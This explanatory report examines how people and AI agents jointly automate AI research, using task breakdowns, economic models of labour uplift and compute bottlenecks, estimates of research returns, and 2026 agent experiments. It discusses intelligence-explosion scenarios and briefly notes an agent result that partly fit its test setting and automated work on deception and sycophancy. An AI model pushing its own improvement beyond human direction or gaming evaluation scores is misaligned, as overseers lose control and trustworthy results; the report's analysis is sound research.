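# How people and AI systems together automate AI research, and what this does to the speed of progress towards AGI

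## What AI research consists of and how AI systems and people divide it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems. A few years ago people did nearly all of it. They now share it with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. Then they copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. Today agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the company's timeline, in which agents build and train the next model, is dated "20XX?".

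Could people and AI systems, working together, reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any AI system can do research alone? And if research sped up a great deal on the way, would anyone outside the companies notice? AGI means, roughly, AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and the position paper *Levels of AGI* (2023) recommends that they state how well a system performs, how general it is and how autonomously it works. Because autonomy is separate from skill, a system could count as AGI on performance and generality while people still direct it.

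### The idea of machines that design machines

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good's core argument starts from a machine that is already ultraintelligent, and leaves open what happens while machines do only part of the designing.

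That intermediate period now gets much more attention. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on an expert workshop about a research pipeline in which AI systems already play an integral part. They write that some observers take this as evidence that full automation is on its way, while others think the partial stage matters in its own right. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report because it left out the possibility that research speeds up substantially before full automation. Anthropic itself describes a future in which people still set directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest, and thinks the evidence points there.

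There is also an economic reason to expect AI research in particular to be automated gradually. According to the essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, companies assign their best people to the abilities that help with AI research, because gains in those abilities compound. Researchers would then see their work change steadily, while a teacher or a novelist would see little change for some time and then a more abrupt shift.

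### One improvement, from idea to training run

Economists who study automation break jobs into tasks, usually with O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations. Its tasks are too broad to describe an AI researcher's week, so the research group Epoch AI drafted a finer list of more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate (Envisioning).

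Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more from the same computing power if it trained on better-filtered text. Somebody first has to decide whether to test this idea before others, and how much computing power to give it. In an earlier Epoch AI study, AI researchers said in interviews that coming up with hypotheses is fast and implementing them is slow, but that both are crucial. Agents can suggest ideas and help to rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. People still make the choice, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Skill at making such choices is called research taste.

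To design the experiment, the team turns its hunch into a fair comparison, such as one between two small models that differ only in the filter, on tests it picks beforehand. Agents can do much of this once they have a goal. In an Anthropic safety project from April 2026, agents designed every experiment after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Agents have automated the build phase more than any other, which here means writing and debugging the filter, the training script and the tests. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct agents and review their work. An automated reviewer also reads each proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. Even so, agents produce code faster than people can check it, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

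A small experiment may only require starting the program, but large runs spread across many machines, and people watch for signs of failure and step in, often by rule of thumb. Epoch AI also counts keeping clusters of chips working and public services stable as part of the run phase. As of March 2026, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI systems help troubleshoot training runs. In one case reported by Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company would have expected it to take two to three days.

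Once both models have finished training, the team analyses the results. Agents can draw the graphs and look for patterns across runs. It is harder to tell whether a gain is real, since the filter might simply have kept text that resembles the tests. Anthropic says people are still better than AI systems at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Last, the team communicates what it found, typically in a memo. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may never need to write these memos, because they could share results with each other another way. For now, the memo informs the decision about whether to use the filter in the final training run, the large and expensive one that produces the next model. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

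People have kept most of the choosing and judging, and one objection is that these are the parts that matter. Anthropic replies that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at this work. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. Anthropic's reply is a good one about the execution of research, but it does less to show that choosing has become unimportant, because a team that can run ten times as many experiments has to pick ten times as many. Anthropic already has this problem, since its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

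### Automation levels

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems do. The table illustrates these automation levels, labeled AL0 to AL5, with a single job.

| Level | Who does the work | Example: finding out why a training run crashed |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People alone | An engineer reads the logs |
| AL1 | People, who occasionally use AI to look something up or brainstorm | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
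| AL2 | People drive and review everything; AI speeds up parts of the task | An AI tool picks out suspicious entries and the engineer follows them up |
| AL3 | AI does large pieces under close direction; people make the decisions and join the pieces | The engineer tells an agent which setting to test, reads the result and chooses the next |
| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a general request; people supervise, correct and approve | The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, which the engineer approves |
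| AL5 | AI alone, or nearly so | The agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

Claude's search for the debugging flag would be at about AL4, as would some of the work of the "automated research intern" that OpenAI says it achieved by September 2026. The company uses this term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which people would also supervise.

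Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. The levels apply to individual tasks, so a company may be at AL4 in building and AL1 in deciding at the same time. An average over all tasks would hide that difference, and nobody yet knows which tasks AI systems must take over before progress accelerates sharply. Epoch AI also notes that future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like today's human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. It says an intelligence explosion could start well before AI systems reach AL5 on every task, since they would already be helping researchers a great deal.

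### What goes into a better model

Labour, from people or AI agents, is only one of the inputs to AI research. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. The final training run needs data and training compute, usually far more compute than any single experiment.

Better algorithms, data and training methods let a company get the same result from less computing power, and researchers call these gains software progress. They multiply with the hardware:

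effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software progress

If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power, and its new methods need a quarter as much for the same result, effective compute rises by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16. Counting in doublings is often easier because they add up, so two from hardware and two from software make four. Faster research mainly raises the software part, while the hardware part depends on chips, electricity and money.

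Some forecasters extend the trend in effective compute until it reaches the amount they think would automate AI research. Epoch AI objects that any estimate of how much computing power would match the world's best researchers rests on "vibes". Effective compute is useful for bookkeeping but a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Much of the confusion about AI's effect on research comes from mixing up three numbers. The filter project illustrates how they differ. Suppose it used to take ten working days, with five spent on coding, three on deciding, designing and analysing, and two on waiting for the experiments to finish. Now an agent makes the coding ten times as fast.

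The task speed-up is how many times faster one given task gets done with AI than without. For coding it is 10.

Labour uplift is how many times faster the researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. AI has cut coding from five days to half a day, and so the total work from eight days to three and a half, which makes the uplift 8 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.3. The two days of waiting have not changed, so the whole project takes 5.5 days instead of ten and finishes about 1.8 times as fast.

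Acceleration is how many times faster overall capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Suppose hardware and software each used to contribute two doublings of effective compute a year, and each doubling raises capabilities by the same amount. If every project now goes 1.8 times as fast, software contributes 3.6 doublings a year, while hardware still contributes two. The total rises from 4 to 5.6 doublings a year, an acceleration of 1.4.

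The example thus gives speedups of 10, 2.3 and 1.4 times for the same agent. Even the 1.4 depends on the company finding 1.8 times as much experiment compute each year to run the faster projects. But the example leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

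*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a labour acceleration of 5 as help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster, but notes that research might not go five times faster as a result. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly points out that even instant coding can at most double research output if the other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half the time.

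People disagree about how to convert labour uplift into acceleration. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as an uplift of about 40x, considers that far too high, and guesses that about 5x would be enough. People who agree on how much AI helps researchers can therefore still disagree widely about how fast AI is improving.

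Faster progress does not by itself show that AI systems sped up the research, because it can have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

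### Three claims to test

The case that people and AI systems could reach AGI together, and sooner than outsiders expect, rests on three claims.

AI systems are taking over research work, and not only writing code. Existing measurements are weakest where this matters most. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide less information about generating ideas and setting priorities.

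Another claim is that AI's help with research speeds up progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback could outpace diminishing returns, where each further gain takes more effort than the last. This is harder to argue for partial automation, because people and the compute available for experiments can still limit this feedback. OpenAI finds that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

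The remaining claim is that part of the rise stays hidden. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the public cannot see inside AI companies, and begins to publish figures on how much of its R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators studied non-public evidence at the company. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it showed overall.

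## Models of how partial automation changes the rate of progress

Economists and AI researchers use models to turn an assumption about how much AI helps with AI research into an estimate of how fast AI improves. They need models because nobody can rerun the past two years of research without AI to see how much slower it would have been. The simplest model covers a single project, and the most elaborate ones cover the whole feedback loop, in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI. Their estimates differ a lot, mostly because of a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

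### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 90% of research work 20 times as fast as people did. A job of 100 hours then takes 10 hours of human work and 4.5 hours of AI work, so it finishes about 6.9 times as fast. The human tenth now fills 69% of the time. Agents that were ten times faster still would raise the speed-up only to 9.6, and instant ones to 10. The company would gain more by handing over half of what people still do, which gives 10.3 even at the original speed. (In the text-filter example, p was 5/8 and s was 10, hence the labour uplift of 2.3.)

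Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, which is a weak point when it is applied to research. A team whose coding takes almost no effort will probably write more code and test more ideas, rather than run the same project faster. Some of that extra testing can replace human judgement about which idea is best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks cannot replace each other, so if people still do a tenth of them, research can go at most 10 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law.

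Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. If humans still do a tenth of the tasks, this value raises the ceiling from 10 to about 370. Research would approach that ceiling only with unlimited AI labour. With AI labour equivalent to 20 times the human staff, the formula would give about 20. The difference between 10 and 370 comes entirely from σ, which is hard to estimate for research tasks. Tadepalli's own simulations vary it from 0 to 0.83.

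Amdahl's law can also apply to what the research produces. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI model whose computation is split between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computation, even perfecting the improvable process only doubles the model's overall efficiency. They expect AI's uneven abilities to produce growth spurts, in which progress is fast on the easy component and stalls on the other.

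### Adding experiment compute

The simplest model with both labour and experiment compute is the Cobb-Douglas function:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a sets how much labour matters. If a is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, ten times the labour makes software progress √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed by 3.2 again, without limit, so in this model enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

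Many people find that hard to believe. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows for inputs that replace each other poorly:

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 today, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5. When ρ is negative, fixed compute caps the speed of progress, however much labour a company adds.

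| Model, with compute fixed | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of model matters a great deal for a thousandfold labour uplift, but less than one might expect for a tenfold one. Companies could exceed a thousandfold uplift if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide the amount of text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates to do a day's worth of research work. They estimate an AI workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's.

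Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They reasoned that if companies shift heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to researchers, the two must be good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well above the value of 1 in a Cobb-Douglas model, which would mean that a shortage of compute would hardly hold research back.

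They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, not just compute in general. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of labour can make up for missing experiments.

Both results come from the same spending. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which looks like substituting computing power for labour. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Measured per experiment, the price was rising and companies kept paying it, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

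Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. They acknowledge that this comes close to fixing the number of frontier experiments by assumption and could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure also looks doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which would make experiment compute nine times as large as training compute. The exercise does show that a lot depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

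### The compute-bottleneck argument

Sceptics of very fast progress argue that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to know what works, so beyond some point additional researchers would only wait for the same chips. Epoch AI made this argument using an estimate from US manufacturing, where labour and capital have a σ of about 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. With that estimate, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today without more compute, as the table shows.

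Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the most detailed reply. Published estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed. But those estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and the bottleneck argument extrapolates them over many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI could provide smarter and faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one.

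Another reply is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that the compute these need does not fall relative to what the largest models use. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a rigid bottleneck, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, because both the number of researchers and the total supply of chips grew enormously in the same decade.

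Forethought's own guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would do little to slow progress until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The author gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

Both sides of this argument also depend on the weight on compute, which the formula sets at ½. With ρ = −0.4, a weight of a quarter would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 32, and a weight of two-thirds would lower it to 2.8. So even if the manufacturing figure for ρ were right for AI research, estimating the ceiling would also require knowing whether AI companies today are shorter of researchers or of chips.

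### From labour uplift to overall progress, and back

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. If ten times the labour makes software progress 3.2 times as fast, and the hardware half continues at its old pace, overall progress goes

0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 2.1

times as fast. A tenfold labour uplift thus roughly doubles the rate at which AI improves.

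*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) follows this chain in reverse and estimates the labour uplift from the overall speed-up. It starts from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Software is only one part of progress, so it would have to advance perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. In a Cobb-Douglas model with equal exponents, the labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up, so it would have to be between 4 and 9. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because ideas get harder to find as research goes faster, and calls the result very uncertain.

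A tenfold uplift in researchers' speed does more than a tenfold increase in staff, because additional people duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponents that economists estimate from payrolls and budgets mostly measure the effect of hiring, so they may understate the effect of making researchers faster.

Working backwards from a target rate of progress to the uplift it requires also magnifies any error in the exponent a. If software supplied half of baseline growth, software progress has to triple to double overall progress. This requires an uplift of 7.4 if a = 0.55, 9 if a = 0.5, and 27 if a = 1/3. The CES model requires an uplift of 22 with ρ = −0.4. With ρ = −1, no uplift is enough, because software progress can at most double, which limits overall progress to 1.5 times its old rate.

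The same arithmetic helps to explain why Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much uplift it takes to double overall progress. Redwood Research interprets Anthropic's estimate as 40x, which would fit an exponent of about 0.3 if software supplied half of progress. Redwood Research's own guess of 5x would fit an exponent of 0.55 if software supplied about 70%. Neither combination is absurd, yet the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. Cotra's 10x is therefore a reasonable central guess, but a measured doubling of progress is weak evidence of how productive researchers have become.

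### Why the uplift has to keep rising

The chain describes the speed of progress at one moment. Over time, returns diminish because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, removing duplicated text from training data helped a lot, but a company can only do it once.

Researchers use r, the returns to research, to mean the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, both triple each year, so r is 1. On these figures, companies have had to triple their research effort every year to keep software efficiency growing at a constant rate.

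If software progress went three times as fast, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year (3 × 3 × 3) instead of threefold. If r is 1, research effort would also have to grow 27-fold a year. Hiring and chip purchases would still provide the usual threefold growth, so AI would have to supply another ninefold every year, on top of the initial jump. If this ninefold growth came entirely through labour with an exponent of 0.5, the labour uplift would have to grow 81-fold a year.

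An AI system that gave a large but constant uplift would therefore produce a burst of progress that faded back to the old rate. The faster pace would last only if the AI kept getting better at research. By this arithmetic, Cotra's step from 4–9x to 10x is modest, since even four months at the faster pace would multiply the necessary uplift by more than four. So either r is well above 1, or the fast pace is very recent, or experiment compute has also grown faster than usual.

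### Full automation and the value of r

Once AI systems do all of the research, better software supplies the extra effort by itself. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Eth and Davidson ask whether this loop could sustain itself with no new hardware at all, and call the result a software intelligence explosion. The usual model is

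growth in software quality per unit of time = c × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is software quality, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, with r = λ/β. With full automation and fixed compute, E grows in proportion to A. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1 progress fades.

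To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. In image recognition, for instance, Eth and Davidson report that the computing power needed to run a leading system fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made the same comparison for several fields, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Tadepalli compares these estimates with others, including an earlier one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues.

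| Estimate | What it measures | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

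Most of the central estimates are above 1, and most of the ranges include values below it.

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the higher figures held. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

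That timetable depends on the separate values of λ and β, not only on r. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the effort more than doubles the speed of research, whereas Tadepalli's model and Whitfill and Wu's model both exclude values above 1, on the grounds that researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about two and a half years. Training time is also a practical limit. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks, while Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could shorten training runs too, and Chan and colleagues add that companies can keep improving a model after its main training run.

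Experiment compute is a bigger problem for these estimates. In a Cobb-Douglas model with fixed compute, only the labour part of research effort grows, so the number that has to exceed 1 is a × r, where a is labour's share of the research input. Ho and Whitfill estimate from company spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of that input. This divides all their estimates of r by three, so even the 1.89 for language models falls to about 0.6. On that assumption, a software intelligence explosion does not happen. It becomes possible if more efficient software also lets researchers run proportionally more useful experiments, because then both inputs grow together. The disagreement about r therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

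The data used to estimate r are also flawed. Counts of language research papers miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may also come from better data, or from a few methods that only help at large scale. Companies could not have benefited from those methods without the growth in hardware, so historical values of r may be too high for a world with fixed compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. The evidence is strong enough to take seriously the possibility that r is above 1, but much too weak to assume that it is.

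### Feedback before full automation

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research. Two models from autumn 2026 cover the transition to that point, which is more relevant to companies now because their workforces combine people and AI.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but that share shrinks as AI improves. Progress can accelerate without limit if two conditions hold. AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does, since otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread ever more thinly over new tasks. AI also has to take over new tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1, and the smaller of the two determines the outcome.

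The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table above. The return for taking over new tasks is 3.45. Tadepalli derives it from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. By this calculation, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

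That result challenges the common view that the last human tasks will hold AI research back. But the transition will probably be less smooth than in the model, which assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Choosing a research direction may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for an AI system than a week of coding. The model also leaves out experiment compute.

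Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research becomes when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than which tasks AI can do. In their calibration, r is 1, and a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capabilities (on their scale) by 6.5%. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least about 15% (1/6.5) more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

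To estimate how close companies are to the threshold, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if staff had no uplift at the start and the fourfold figure is right, which they doubt, uplift grew by about 9% per point. By this measure, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the recent figure is higher. If overall research productivity rose from 4 to 10 times its original level within the next six points, the loop would pass the threshold.

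Even below the threshold, AI can make progress much faster for as long as the supply of people, chips and money keeps growing, and all three are growing now.

### Compute bought because researchers got faster

Most of these models hold compute fixed, or let it grow at its old rate, to isolate the effect of AI labour. A real company would respond to faster researchers by buying more chips for them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to scale up R&D compute in proportion to the uplift, since researchers with ten times as many ideas add little if they cannot test them.

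Tadepalli models software progress with a Cobb-Douglas function that has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. A tenfold labour uplift alone makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast. If software supplied half of baseline progress, overall progress is then 2.3 times as fast. If the company also raises R&D compute tenfold, software progress becomes ten times as fast and overall progress 5.5 times as fast.

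Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's measured acceleration, although this depends on how one assigns the credit. If the company bought the additional chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the additional compute. An estimate of what AI caused should therefore count both, but they should be counted separately when assessing whether a limit on R&D compute would slow progress.

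A proportional response also requires chips to be available at a steady price. A company can buy or rent more chips, or divert them from model training and paying customers, but each option becomes more expensive as the company needs more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Growth this fast eases the bottleneck considerably, but a sudden tenfold uplift would still outpace it.

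Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their full model and expect it to be slower than the software loop. It could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but not a long period of faster progress.

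## Experiments on AI systems doing research alone

Every model of the feedback between AI and AI research depends on an estimate of which research tasks AI systems can take over. The most direct way to estimate this is to give an agent a research problem and a budget, let it work alone, and compare its results with people's. In experiments from 2026, agents beat experienced researchers at some problems within hours, but failed at others after days of work and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

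### Reproducing papers and writing code

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper from its code and data, which takes many of the practical skills of research but no new ideas. In 2024 models succeeded at about 20% of its tasks, and Anthropic reports that they scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and a bug report, and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores on this benchmark also rose close to the maximum, from the low single digits, in two years, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. At that level, errors in the benchmark can affect a score as much as the model's ability does.

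Saturated benchmarks cannot show whether newer models are still improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) have also run into this problem, and they report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. CORE-Bench and SWE-bench also leave out most of what makes research difficult, since somebody has already decided what to run and what counts as success. Newer benchmarks leave more of the work to the agent. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents carry out post-training, the phase that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

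### Improving a score

Agents do best when they can measure their own progress. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they are weak evidence of how much faster a real training run could go.

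The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 safety project worked on a less routine problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model supervising it. On the project's scale, 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so part of that 97% probably reflects a good fit to the test setting.

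In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' code and results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

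For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours developing their own ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

This comparison heavily favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and revise their methods, while the people could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. And on three of the seven failures the agents had very little to beat, because no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

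In the same project, Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that on problems with good benchmarks, agents no longer need a person to choose a good direction for them. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents had read the same literature, most of it presumably written by people.

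### Inventing a method

Epoch AI designed a test called InnovationEval to find out whether models can come up with new ideas, which they don't necessarily need in order to raise a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. It used a recent paper by human researchers that the models had not seen in training. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and no internet access, and had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

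On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's method at 2%, effectively no improvement.

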